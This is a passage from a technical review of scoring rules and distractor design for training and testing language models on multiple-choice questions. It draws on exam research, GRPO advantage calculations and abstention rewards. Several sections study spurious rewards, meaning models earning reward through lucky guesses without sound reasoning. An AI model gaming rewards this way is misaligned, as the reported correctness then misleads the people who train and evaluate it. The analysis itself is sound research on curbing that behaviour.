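| 6 | 79.6% | 57.9% | 71.2% | 49.7% |
| 8 | 76.8% | 58.2% | 67.7% | 48.4% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 58.6% | 68.7% | 50.1% |

The models generally did best when the test had the same number of options as the training questions, or close to it. Across all five tests, training with many options had little benefit on average. Qwen2-7B scored 58.9% after training with two options and 58.8% with ten. Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.1% with two options and about 66% with any larger number.

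This pattern remains after the known-or-guessed formula corrects the test scores for lucky guesses. The formula estimates that the Llama model trained with two options could answer 61% of the questions without guessing on the two-option test, but only 47% of the same questions on the ten-option test. After training with ten options, the estimate was 54% on both tests. For Qwen2-7B, the estimates on the two-option and ten-option tests were 55% and 41% after two-option training, and 37% and 45% after ten-option training.

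Part of the cause seems to be a tendency to choose certain letters. Although Guo and colleagues spread the right answers evenly over the letters A to J, the models trained with two options still picked A and B too often. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, also had difficulty with the change of format. It gained only 0.3 points on the ten-option test from two-option training, compared with 5.3 points from ten-option training.

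A developer who doesn't know the test format can train on a mix of formats. Training on an even mixture of the five versions gave averages of 66.0% for Llama and 58.8% for Qwen2-7B, each close to that model's best result from a single version. *Fixed or mixed* compared exams with fixed and varying numbers of answer options in a course on monitoring babies before birth. Reliability was 0.82 for the exam with varying numbers of options, 0.78 for the one with three options and 0.79 for the one with four.

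Research on exams also suggests that extra options achieve little. Rodriguez (2014) summarises a 2005 meta-analysis of 27 articles, which concluded that three options are best in most settings. Going from four or five options to three had little or no effect on average difficulty, discrimination or reliability. Shorter questions can also make scores more reliable, because they leave time for more questions. According to *A comparison of 3- and 4-option multiple-choice items*, up to 16% more questions fit in an hour.

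### Distractors that nobody picks

Fewer options work well in exams partly because many distractors attract hardly anyone. Test developers call a distractor non-functional if few examinees choose it, for example fewer than 5% (*Rarely selected distractors in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations*). In *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions*, only 13.8% of questions in tests written by teaching staff had three functioning distractors, and just over 70% had one or two.

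Professional tests have the same problem. Haladyna and Downing, in *How Many Options is Enough for a Multiple-Choice Test Item?* (1993), examined three testing programmes and found that questions seldom had more than three useful options, counting the right answer. Removing an option that no student picks makes almost no difference to students, but it raises the success rate of a model that picks letters at random.

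Guo and colleagues measure the strength of a distractor as its share of a model's wrong answers. If three of the five failed rollouts on the question about the pregnant woman chose ceftriaxone and two chose ciprofloxacin, their strengths are 0.6 and 0.4, and doxycycline's is zero. The measure is imprecise when the sample is small. A distractor that the model picks 5% of the time has a 66% chance of never appearing in eight responses.

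Researchers cut the MMLU-Pro questions down to the right answer and one distractor, trained models on them with eight responses per question, and then tested the models on the ten-option test.

| Distractor kept | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 49.36% | 39.87% |
| Random | 52.44% | 46.66% |
| Strongest | 53.22% | 46.98% |

A blind guess succeeds half the time in all three conditions, so the quality of the distractor must explain the differences. The paper concludes that strong distractors are essential, but its results show more clearly that very weak ones do harm. The strongest distractor beat a random one by only 0.8 and 0.3 points, which could easily be chance on a test of about 1,400 questions. With the weakest distractors, the models soon answered many questions correctly in every rollout, which left nothing to learn from those questions. Their responses also became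 shorter.

### Iterative Distractor Curation

Guo and colleagues used these findings to design a procedure for improving distractors, called Iterative Distractor Curation. It keeps the question and the right answer, and works as follows:

1. Ask the model the question several times, without letting it reason, and keep each distractor that it chooses at least once.
2. If this leaves too few distractors, have a second model, the generator, write the missing ones. Reject any that mean the same as the right answer. Ask the question again with the new options, and keep those that the model chooses.
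3. Once there are enough distractors, have the generator write a rival to the weakest one. Replace the old distractor if the new one is stronger.
4. Continue with step 2 or 3 for seven rounds in total, recording each set of options and the model's success rate.
5. Among the sets with the most working distractors, use the one with the lowest success rate. Fill any remaining gaps with original distractors.

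If the model never chooses doxycycline for the pregnant woman, the generator might suggest ampicillin instead. It is tempting because it is safe in pregnancy, but many of the bacteria that cause these infections resist it. Since the model has to answer immediately, the procedure selects distractors that the model tends to choose when it doesn't reason, so skipping the reasoning should earn less reward.

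Guo and colleagues applied the procedure to MedQA's training questions and compared it with training on the original questions and with three ways of removing the options. The table gives average accuracy on five medical benchmarks.

| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.39% | 48.63% |
| Original multiple choice | 40.89% | 49.45% |
| Options removed from every question | 40.83% | 50.46% |
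| Unsuitable questions dropped, options removed from the rest | 40.89% | 50.91% |
| Rewritten as open questions by a model | 40.36% | 50.49% |
| Multiple choice with curated distractors | 42.62% | 51.90% |

Curation did best on average for both models, but four of the five benchmarks are multiple-choice, which puts training on open questions at a disadvantage. On PubMedQA, which the study used as a short-answer test, the Llama model scored 77.6% after curation and between 78.3% and 78.8% after the three kinds of conversion. Qwen2-7B also did best with curation on PubMedQA.

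The gains of 1.7 and 2.5 points over training on the original questions are less certain than they look. Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random seeds, and the curated runs again averaged 42.6% and 51.8%. But the scores reported for the original questions, which average 39.3% and 48.6%, almost match those of the untrained models in the first comparison on each benchmark. The repeats may therefore show a stable gain over no training without confirming the gain over training on the original questions.

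The procedure takes about an hour and a half for a training run of 18 to 20 hours. It also doesn't need a stronger model. When each model wrote its own distractors, Qwen2-7B averaged 42.4% and Llama averaged 52.5%. Results were similar for Qwen2.5-14B, which rose from 53.9% with the original questions to between 54.8% and 55.3%, depending on which model wrote the distractors. In the only test outside medicine, on law questions, curation raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 68.3% to 71.1%, but the test had only about 100 questions. Nobody appears to have tried the procedure on a leading model, which might rarely fall for distractors written this way.

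### Fewer spurious rewards

Guo and colleagues also measured spurious reward rates directly. They used DeepSeek-V3.1 to judge the answers and reasoning in both models' responses, and people checked its judgments. Using ten options instead of two lowered the rate from 0.241 to 0.095, and using curated distractors lowered it from 0.260 to 0.110. The first comparison had 400 pairs of responses and the second had 200, so these differences are too large to be sampling error.

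If all the spurious rewards had come from random guessing, going from two options to ten would have cut the rate to a fifth, or about 0.05. The actual rate was twice that, so other kinds of unjustified answer probably remained. Fewer spurious rewards didn't reliably lead to higher accuracy either. Qwen2-7B's average was nearly the same after training with two options as with ten. But the benchmarks score only final answers, so an improvement in reasoning might not show up in them.

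Choosing the distractors that the model picks most often can make a question so hard that working through it succeeds less often than chance, and training will then favour guessing. Before using a curated question, a developer could sample some responses with full reasoning to check that they are correct more often than chance.

A new distractor can also be correct. In 222 of 5,000 questions (4.44%), the equivalence check found at least one candidate with the same meaning as the right answer, such as "Thiamine" for "Vitamin B1". The procedure replaced these candidates, but the check looks only for identical meaning, so it would miss fosfomycin as a distractor for nitrofurantoin, although both are defensible treatments. A model with some medical knowledge might choose fosfomycin often, and the procedure would then count it as a strong distractor. The generator also sometimes misinterprets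 the question. In the paper's worked example, about a patient with a heart murmur, it attributes the correct murmur to a leaking mitral valve, when the case describes a hole between the lower chambers of the heart.

A model can still recall an answer when the question has new distractors or an open format. The eight-guess filter used by Du and colleagues would remove many questions whose answers the model remembers, but also some that it can solve properly right away.

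## Formula scoring, which subtracts a fraction of the wrong answers

Developers can make lucky guesses rarer with better distractors or open answers, but they can also keep the same questions and change the scoring. The oldest such method, formula scoring, subtracts part of a mark for each wrong answer so that blind guessing gains nothing on average. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, 2023) traces the general rule to a 1924 article by Holzinger. McCall had described the two-option version, right answers minus wrong ones, in 1920.

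### Where the penalty comes from

Suppose that examinees either know the answer to a question or pick blindly among its k options. Those who know are always right, so every wrong answer comes from a blind guess. Blind guesses fail k − 1 times for every success, so W wrong answers suggest about W/(k − 1) lucky ones. Subtracting these from the number of right answers, R, gives the formula score:

R − W/(k − 1)

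In Frary's example, an examinee takes a test of 50 five-option questions, gets 25 right and 12 wrong, and leaves 13 blank. The 12 wrong answers suggest 15 blind guesses, three of them lucky, so the score is 25 − 12/4 = 22.

For a single question, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1/(k − 1), and an omission earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right therefore earns, on average,

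p − (1 − p)/(k − 1) = (kp − 1)/(k − 1)

which is zero when p = 1/k, the success rate of a blind guess. Guessing after ruling out an option earns more than that:

| Options ruled out, of four | Chance of being right | Average mark, number-right | Average mark, formula scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Early instructions told examinees not to guess. In 1967 the psychometrician Frederick Davis objected that people who ignored this advice would probably outscore equally able people who followed it. Since then, most instructions have advised examinees to omit a question only if they cannot rule out any of the options.

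Blind guessers score zero on average under formula scoring, but their individual scores vary a lot with luck. Someone who guesses blindly on all 40 questions of a four-option test can expect 10 right answers and a formula score of zero. But about one such person in twenty will get at least 15 right and score about 6.7 or more after the penalty. Frary points out that a lucky examinee does just as well, relative to the others, as under number-right scoring.

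The penalty also treats every mistake as a guess. A student who takes the pregnant woman's bladder infection for a kidney infection, and so chooses ceftriaxone, loses a third of a mark, the same as a student who picks it at random.

If nobody omits anything, the formula changes very little. On a test of N questions, W is then N − R, and the score becomes

R − (N − R)/(k − 1) = (kR − N)/(k − 1)

Formula scoring is a linear transformation of the number of right answers. It stretches and shifts everyone's score in the same way, so the ranking stays the same.

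Kanzow's review found 21 scoring rules in 258 sources, some of which subtract as many as three marks for a wrong answer. An examinee who knows half the answers on a five-option test and guesses the rest can expect a score anywhere from −60% to 92%, depending on the rule. Because the review assumes that examinees answer every question, the expected score rises linearly with knowledge under all 21 rules. Under that assumption, the choice of rule affects where to set the pass mark but not how examinees rank by expected score.

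### The dispute over exams

The derivation is easy to criticize because it assumes that examinees either know an answer or guess at random, when most know something about most questions. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, calls this assumption "usually totally implausible" and defends formula scoring on other grounds. According to *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring*, his defense requires that examinees who face a penalty omit only those questions on which they would otherwise have guessed completely at random.

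Suppose a student omits ten four-option questions for this reason. Under number-right scoring, the student would guess on all ten and gain 2.5 marks on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. These guesses contain no information about ability, so they only add noise. Under formula scoring, the ten omitted questions each score zero, which makes the total a more precise measure of ability.

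The size of this benefit depends on how one measures it. Lord calculated in *Formula Scoring and Validity* (1962) that giving up formula scoring usually lowers a test's validity only slightly when measured as a correlation, but that the loss can look larger when expressed as the extra questions needed to make up for it. *The effect of a 'don't know' option on test scores* (1999), which compared true–false tests at a medical school, found a reliability of 0.72 with formula scoring and 0.66 without it, though the formula scores were more biased. The test without formula scoring would need about a third more questions to reach 0.72, according to the standard equation relating reliability to test length.

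People differ in how readily they leave a question blank, which is one likely source of bias. If they omit questions they could have answered at better than chance, Lord's condition fails and they lose marks they deserved. Frary lists evidence on both sides. In 1977 Cross and Frary found that examinees did better than chance on questions they had previously omitted, and that the gains were related to personality. In 1984 Angoff and Schrader concluded from large samples that such answers would be right no more often than by chance. In 1986 Albanese reanalysed their results and found above-chance success in one phase of the study.

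Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, reject formula scoring even for perfectly rational examinees. An examinee who wants the highest expected score always does at least as well by answering as by omitting, so the penalty removes the reason to guess blindly but gives no reason to leave a question blank. They argue that good instructions for everyone else are very hard to write, because people misjudge their own uncertainty and may care about things other than the expected score. They recommend number-right scoring instead. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali (2004), in *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests*, go further and call formula scoring irrational.

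The dispute over formula scoring is also about differences between men and women. Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2021), in *Brave boys and play-it-safe girls*, analysed about 10,000 mathematics tests in which omitted answers earned credit on half the questions and scored the same as wrong answers on the other half. Female participants left significantly more questions blank than male participants when omitted answers earned credit.

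The pattern varies. WIA Report's *Research Examines How Men and Women Differ in Answering Multiple-Choice Test Questions* (2024) describes an exam that reduced its number of options between 2014 and 2015, after which candidates answered nine more questions on average. Men and women skipped similar numbers of questions overall, but women were more likely to skip questions among candidates in the top half, and men were more likely to among those in the bottom fifth. The researchers favour reducing or abolishing penalties.

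Some examinees still leave questions blank when there is no penalty for wrong answers. Andrà and Magnano (2011), in *Multiple-choice math tests*, cite figures from 1984 for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study, which had recently switched to number-right scoring. Only 44% of examinees answered every question, and 5% left at least 20 blank, although blanks could not help them. The SAT, an American college admissions test, dropped its quarter-mark penalty in 2016.

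Andrà and Magnano also question how much guessing there is to correct. They analysed entrance tests at the University of Turin, where wrong and omitted answers both scored zero. Two sets of mathematics questions went to 500 and 409 students, and a set on Italian vocabulary and grammar went to another 500. All the questions had four options, so if students who didn't know an answer picked at random, an item response model with a guessing floor of 0.25 should fit the data better than a two-parameter model without a floor.

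| Question set | Reliability, two-parameter model | Reliability, guessing floor fixed at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 2004 | 0.954 | 0.944 |
| Mathematics, 2005 | 0.930 | 0.915 |
| Vocabulary and grammar | 0.957 | 0.979 |

The floor helped only for the language questions. Andrà and Magnano think guessing is less common when a question has to be worked out, partly because test writers often base mathematical distractors on typical errors, which lead students to a specific wrong answer. They describe the results as preliminary, and the differences in reliability are small. But if they are right, W/(k − 1) overestimates the number of lucky guesses on mathematics tests, because many wrong answers come from failed attempts.

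*Efficient Scoring of Multiple-Choice tests* (Direr, 2025) examines which marks for wrong answers and omissions give the most accurate estimate of ability, assuming that examinees dislike losses. On a short test, weak examinees' answers are mostly noise, so a small positive mark for omission improves accuracy despite adding some bias. On a very long test, the luck averages out, and a negative mark for omission works better because it pushes everyone to answer. According to Direr's summary, *How to score a multiple choice test?*, number-right scoring becomes efficient above 80 questions. In the simulations, tests using either number-right or formula scoring needed about 30% more questions on average to match the accuracy of the best rule.

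Frary advises considering the penalty mainly for highly speeded tests and for very difficult tests with low pass marks, where many examinees can't rule out even one option. Training often includes questions this hard for the model. But the penalty helps on exams because some examinees leave questions blank, and a model in training may not be able to do that.

### When the model must answer

Most of the objections to using formula scoring with human test-takers don't apply to a model in training, because it has no scoring instructions to misread and adapts to whatever earns more reward. The difficulty is how the training algorithm uses the penalty.

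Suppose the model answers the question about the pregnant woman eight times, must choose a letter each time, and gets two right. Without a penalty, the rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. With a penalty of 1/3, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.577.

| Scoring | Reward, right | Reward, wrong | GRPO advantage, right | GRPO advantage, wrong | Dr. GRPO advantage, right | Dr. GRPO advantage, wrong |
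|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 0 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Formula scoring | 1 | −0.33 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 1.00 | −0.33 |

Original GRPO computes the same advantages with or without the penalty for wrong answers, because the penalty only shifts and stretches the rewards, and GRPO normalizes them within each group. *Shop-R1* (2025), which trains models to imitate online shoppers, makes the same point about negative rewards for failure. As in the old result about examinees, formula scoring doesn't change how rollouts compare with one another unless some leave a question blank.

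Under Dr. GRPO, the penalty multiplies each advantage by k/(k − 1), so training takes larger steps in the same direction. The noise correction would produce the same weighting if it used a separate error rate for each question, and both give the most weight to the questions that are easiest to guess. Original GRPO would cancel such a weighting when it standardises rewards, which is why *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which scales rewards by question for a different purpose, applies its multiplier after standardisation.

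Developers sometimes penalise wrong answers without allowing abstention. In *GRPO-LEAD*, Zhang and Zuo (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a reward of −1 for a wrong answer. A correct answer earned about 1, slightly more if it was shorter than the other correct answers to the same question and slightly less if it was longer. They argue that the penalty deters guessing because the expected reward is positive only when the model is right more than half the time. But GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, so the sign of the expected reward makes no difference.

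The penalty does make length matter less here. In a group with four right answers, two of them one standard deviation shorter than average and two one standard deviation longer, the short ones have an advantage about 0.20 higher than the long ones if wrong answers earn 0. If wrong answers earn −1, the reward gap between right and wrong answers doubles, and after standardisation the difference in advantage between the short and long answers falls to about 0.10.

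The results fit this explanation. Adding the penalty increased the average response length on 2024 AIME problems from 5,323 to 6,104 tokens, while accuracy rose from 45.8% to 47.0%. On the 2025 problems, responses also became longer, and accuracy rose from 32.5% to 34.5%. Zhang and Zuo interpret the extra length as the model taking more care to be correct. A weaker incentive to be brief would have much the same effect, and a run with half the length reward and no penalty would help distinguish between these explanations.

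### When the model may abstain

If the model can answer "I don't know", a group can contain three different rewards, and standardisation no longer cancels the penalty. When a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1/(k − 1), answering earns more on average than abstaining if the chance of being right is above 1/k, the confidence threshold.

| Possible answers | Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence threshold |
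|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

Because the thresholds are low, the penalty removes little more than the incentive to guess blindly. A model that rules out ciprofloxacin and doxycycline for the pregnant woman and then picks at random between the other two antibiotics earns 0.33 on average. Training will therefore reinforce guessing over abstaining, even though half of those guesses will be ceftriaxone, which is wrong.

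The penalty almost disappears on open questions. With a thousand possible answers, as on the AIME, a wrong answer loses about a thousandth of a mark, and k is undefined for a free-text question. The formula corrects for the chance of guessing the right answer blindly, which is tiny here, but doesn't account for the harm a wrong answer might do. To make a model decline to answer such questions, a developer needs a larger penalty that doesn't depend on the number of options, which the next section covers.

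To see how the classical penalty affects individual responses, suppose a model produces eight rollouts on a four-option question. It guesses blindly in four of them, getting one right, and abstains in the other four.

| Response | Number | GRPO advantage, no penalty | GRPO advantage, formula scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess | 1 | +2.65 | +2.45 |
| Wrong guess | 3 | −0.38 | −0.82 |
| Abstention | 4 | −0.38 | 0 |

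The lucky guess keeps nearly all of its advantage, just as a lucky examinee keeps the gain. The correction comes entirely from the wrong guesses, which now have a lower advantage than abstentions. Without the penalty, the four guesses have an average advantage of +0.38, so training favours guessing over abstaining. The penalty reduces that average to zero, the same as for the abstentions.

Exactly one of the four guesses in this group succeeds, but in practice the number varies. All four fail about 32% of the time. The rewards then differ only by the penalty, and dividing by their small standard deviation gives each guess an advantage of −1 and each abstention +1. Averaged over all possible outcomes, blind guesses have an advantage of about −0.21 and abstentions +0.21, whereas both averages are zero under Dr. GRPO. So in small groups, original GRPO makes formula scoring somewhat stricter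 than it is on an exam. In this example, answers have to be right about 34.5% of the time, instead of 25%, to do as well as abstentions. The difference fades as groups get larger.

The penalty doesn't encourage the model to work through hard questions. In the earlier case, where working succeeds only 15% of the time on a four-option question, working now earns −0.13 on average, while guessing blindly and abstaining both average zero. Training would still move the model away from working through such questions, though it could now move towards abstaining as well as guessing.

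Test makers can also reward omissions instead of punishing errors, by giving 1 for a right answer, 1/k for an omission and 0 for a wrong answer. This is a linear transformation of the formula score, but *Test item response time and the response likelihood* (2009) notes that people seem to prefer it to a penalty, and that some studies found it more reliable. The choice between the two can't matter to a model that never sees the scoring rule. On a four-option question, rewards of 1, 0.25 and 0 give the same standardised advantages as 1, 0 and −1/3.

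These consequences follow only if some rollouts abstain, since otherwise the penalty again has no effect under original GRPO. They have been derived but apparently not tested, as no published run appears to have trained a model with the 1/(k − 1) penalty.

### Six scoring schemes on 31 language models

Researchers have used the classical penalty to test language models. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) suggested borrowing it, along with other scoring methods, from education to deter guessing. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compared six such schemes on 31 models, using questions from ARC (grade-school science), MMLU, and SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects). The study changed only the prompts and the scoring, without training any model.

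One scheme, negative marking, is formula scoring with the option to abstain. Two others ask for stated confidence, which a later section covers. The remaining three work as follows:

- In elimination scoring, the model lists the options it believes are wrong. It earns the share of distractors that it has eliminated, or nothing if it eliminates the right answer.
- A version with negative marking gives 1/(k − 1) for each distractor eliminated and −1 for eliminating the right answer.
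- In answer-until-correct scoring, the model tries again each time it is wrong. On a four-option question it earns 1 for success on the first attempt, 2/3 on the second, 1/3 on the third and 0 on the fourth.

The researchers compared each scheme's ranking of the models with the ranking by ordinary accuracy to find out whether the schemes measure anything new. On ARC, the rank correlation was 0.94 for negative marking, 0.86 for answer-until-correct and 0.80 for both versions of elimination. Rephrasing the ordinary prompt gave 0.93, so negative marking changed the ranking no more than rewording the prompt did.

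Test theory predicts this if models rarely abstain, and most of them rarely did on ARC and MMLU. Abstention was more common on SuperGPQA. OpenAI's GPT models were among the least likely to abstain, with six of the eight lowest abstention rates on SuperGPQA. Command-R+, an older model from Cohere, had the highest abstention rate on all three question sets.

The published scores also give some idea of whether abstaining paid off. MMLU questions have four options, so a model's accuracy determines the formula score it would get by answering every question. The table compares that score with the score under negative marking for three of the models.

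| Model | Accuracy | Formula score if it answered everything | Score with negative marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.8% | 91.7% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.2% | 81.6% | 81.2% |
| Command-R+ | 75.1% | 66.8% | 61.8% |

The two GPT models scored about the same as they would have without abstaining. Command-R+ lost five points, probably because it abstained on questions it would have answered with better than chance accuracy, as the cautious examinees did in Cross and Frary's study. The change of prompt may explain part of the loss, although rephrasing the ordinary prompt changed this model's accuracy by only half a point.

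Elimination scoring gives credit for partial knowledge without requiring a guess, which would be useful in training. A model that can rule out only ciprofloxacin and doxycycline earns 2/3 for saying so. Under number-right scoring it would have to pick one of the other two antibiotics and earn 1 or 0. A group of rollouts can therefore receive several different rewards even if none abstains, so standardisation would not cancel the effect.

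But the plain version is easy to exploit. *More "Oust The Incorrect"*, a note on an elimination rule of this kind, warns that examinees can gain points by eliminating options blindly. On a four-option question, crossing out two options at random keeps the right answer half the time and scores 1/3 on average, more than the 1/4 from a blind guess under number-right scoring. Negative marking removes this advantage, since crossing out one option at random scores (3/4)(1/3) − 1/4 = 0 on average. If a model crosses out all but one option, it scores 1 when the remaining option is right and −1/3 when it is wrong, as in formula scoring.

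Some models had trouble with the format. Llama-3.1-70B scored only 14% with plain elimination on both ARC and MMLU, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 68% and 54%. *Check The Scoreboard* attributes the Llama models' low scores to a reluctance to rule out options. A developer using elimination scores as rewards would need to check that the model can follow the instructions, because otherwise early training might mostly teach it the format.

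Comparing a model's answers across formats can also reveal guesses. The researchers checked whether models contradicted themselves by eliminating the option they had chosen under number-right scoring. Larger models and those that reason before answering were generally more consistent. A developer could run the same check on rewarded answers, much like the shuffling test.

Answer-until-correct scoring agreed best with human preferences in LLM Arena, a site where users vote on models' responses. As a training reward, it has two drawbacks. Blind guessing earns 0.5 on average on a four-option question, twice as much as under number-right scoring, because second and third attempts also earn credit. It also uses many more input tokens on hard questions with many options, because the model must reread the question and its earlier wrong answers at every attempt. On SuperGPQA, the median input was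 45,695 tokens, compared with 1,602 for number-right scoring.

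## Rewarding the model for declining to answer

The classical penalty for wrong answers removes only the incentive to guess blindly, and on open questions it almost vanishes. A developer who also wants a model to decline doubtful questions can choose a larger penalty. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

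p − (1 − p)L

which is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). This is the confidence threshold. To get a threshold of t, the developer sets L = t/(1 − t). Formula scoring is the special case L = 1/(k − 1), with its threshold of 1/k.

Suppose a model has narrowed the choice for the pregnant woman to two antibiotics, so a guess has a 50% chance of being right. On average, guessing gains 0.33 points under formula scoring, breaks even when L = 1, and loses 1 point when L = 3.

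### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Most tests of language models set L to zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. Under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never a model's best response, because even a poor guess might earn a point. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. A developer who chooses training methods by benchmark scores will tend to get a model that guesses.

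Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (The preprint misprints the 3 as 2.) Stating the rule lets one model adapt to each threshold, an ability they call behavioural calibration. Without a stated rule, no single model can be best under every penalty, because a cautious model scores better than a less cautious one when the penalty is harsh but worse when it is mild.

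The table shows how these penalties act in training. It uses the group of eight rollouts from the previous section, with one lucky guess, three wrong guesses and four abstentions. The advantages are centred, as in Dr. GRPO.

| Penalty L | Threshold | Lucky guess | Each abstention | Each wrong guess | Average of the four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 25% | +1.00 | 0 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | +1.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
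| 3 | 75% | +2.00 | +1.00 | −2.00 | −1.00 |
| 9 | 90% | +4.25 | +3.25 | −5.75 | −3.25 |

The lucky guess has the largest advantage in every row, 1 more than an abstention. A larger penalty increases the lucky guess's advantage by lowering the group's mean reward. The penalty discourages guessing only by making it worse than abstaining on average, so the model must fail often enough for the wrong guesses to outweigh the lucky ones.

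### Training with a fixed penalty

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with GRPO and rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The training questions were factual ones from a set called CRAG, and a language model judged the answers. They also tried other rewards for abstaining. If an abstention earns a and a wrong answer −1, the threshold is (1 + a)/2, so values of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to penalties of 1/3, 1 and 3 in the rule above. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that could read retrieved documents:

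| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| −1 (same as a wrong answer) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 68% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 76% |

When abstaining earned the same reward as a wrong answer, the model almost completely stopped abstaining. When abstaining earned a reward of 0 instead, the model gave 3.7 points fewer right answers and 20.1 points fewer wrong ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

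Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward of 0 for declining to answer is best. However, they measure success as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is what the neutral reward trains the model to maximize. If a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a right one earns, the run with a reward of 0.5 scores higher, at 3.1 points per hundred questions against −1.6 for the neutral run.

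They also tested the model on questions that name two candidates, such as which of two things is larger. Wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5%. Abstentions rose by only about 4 points, so most of the fall came from more right answers. With a threshold of 50%, even a blind guess on such questions breaks even, so a model gains nothing by abstaining. Deterring these guesses requires a penalty greater than 1.

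*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the reward for abstaining on four-option questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. It trained two small models, Granite with 2 billion parameters and Qwen with 4 billion.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
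|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% |

The first row is equivalent to formula scoring. Adding 0.5 to rewards of 1, −0.5 and −1 and dividing by 1.5 gives 1, 0 and −1/3, the classical marks for a four-option question. Jha and colleagues don't present it as a test of formula scoring, but it appears to be the closest to one in a training run. Both models abstained on about 7% of questions before training and stopped abstaining under this reward. This is expected, given the low threshold, for models that can usually do better than chance.

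Accuracy is also a simple explanation for the difference between the two models. A model that can't tell which questions it will get wrong does best to answer every question when the threshold is below its average accuracy, and none when the threshold is above it. Granite was right 46.8% of the time before training, and it went from answering nearly everything to abstaining on most questions when the threshold rose from 37.5% to 50%. Qwen was right 67.5% of the time, above every threshold in the table. Granite could partly tell which questions it would get wrong, since at a threshold of 50% it was right on 15 of every 21 questions it answered. But the test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

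The reward alone never taught Granite to abstain on open mathematics problems. Before training, it had said "I don't know" to only 0.03% of the problems, so there were almost no abstentions to reinforce. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained it to imitate solutions in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. After reinforcement learning, it was right on 35% of the problems, wrong on 26% and abstained on 39%. They point out that this halved the untrained model's wrong answers. But reinforcement learning without the imitation step had reached 66% right and 34% wrong. Compared with that run, adding the imitation step lowered right answers by 31 points and wrong answers by 8, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least about four times the reward for a right one.

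### When the model abstains on everything

Granite's 100% abstention isn't unusual. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, with the same rewards of 1, 0 and −1. With 64 questions per batch, the model soon abstained on every question. Every advantage was then zero, so the model could not learn to start answering again.

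They trace the collapse to groups that contain only abstentions and wrong answers, which are common early in training. Abstentions always have a positive advantage there, and under original GRPO the size of the penalty doesn't change the advantages. With three abstentions and five wrong answers, each abstention gets +1.29 and each wrong answer −0.77, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points or 0.01. The model therefore learns to abstain before exploring which questions it could learn to answer.

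A larger penalty also discourages practice on hard questions more than formula scoring does. In the earlier case where working succeeds 15% of the time and guessing 25%, a penalty of 1 gives average rewards of −0.70 for working, −0.50 for guessing and 0 for abstaining.

KARL bases the reward on the group of rollouts. If at least one rollout is right, right answers earn 1 and everything else earns −1, including abstentions. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. In the first stage of training, half the questions use this rule and the other half use an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, so that the model keeps trying to answer. In the second stage, all questions use the new rule.

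| Training | Llama: right / wrong / abstained | Llama: right minus wrong | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% / 55.3% / 6.0% | −16.6 | 23.0% / 44.5% / 32.5% | −21.5 |
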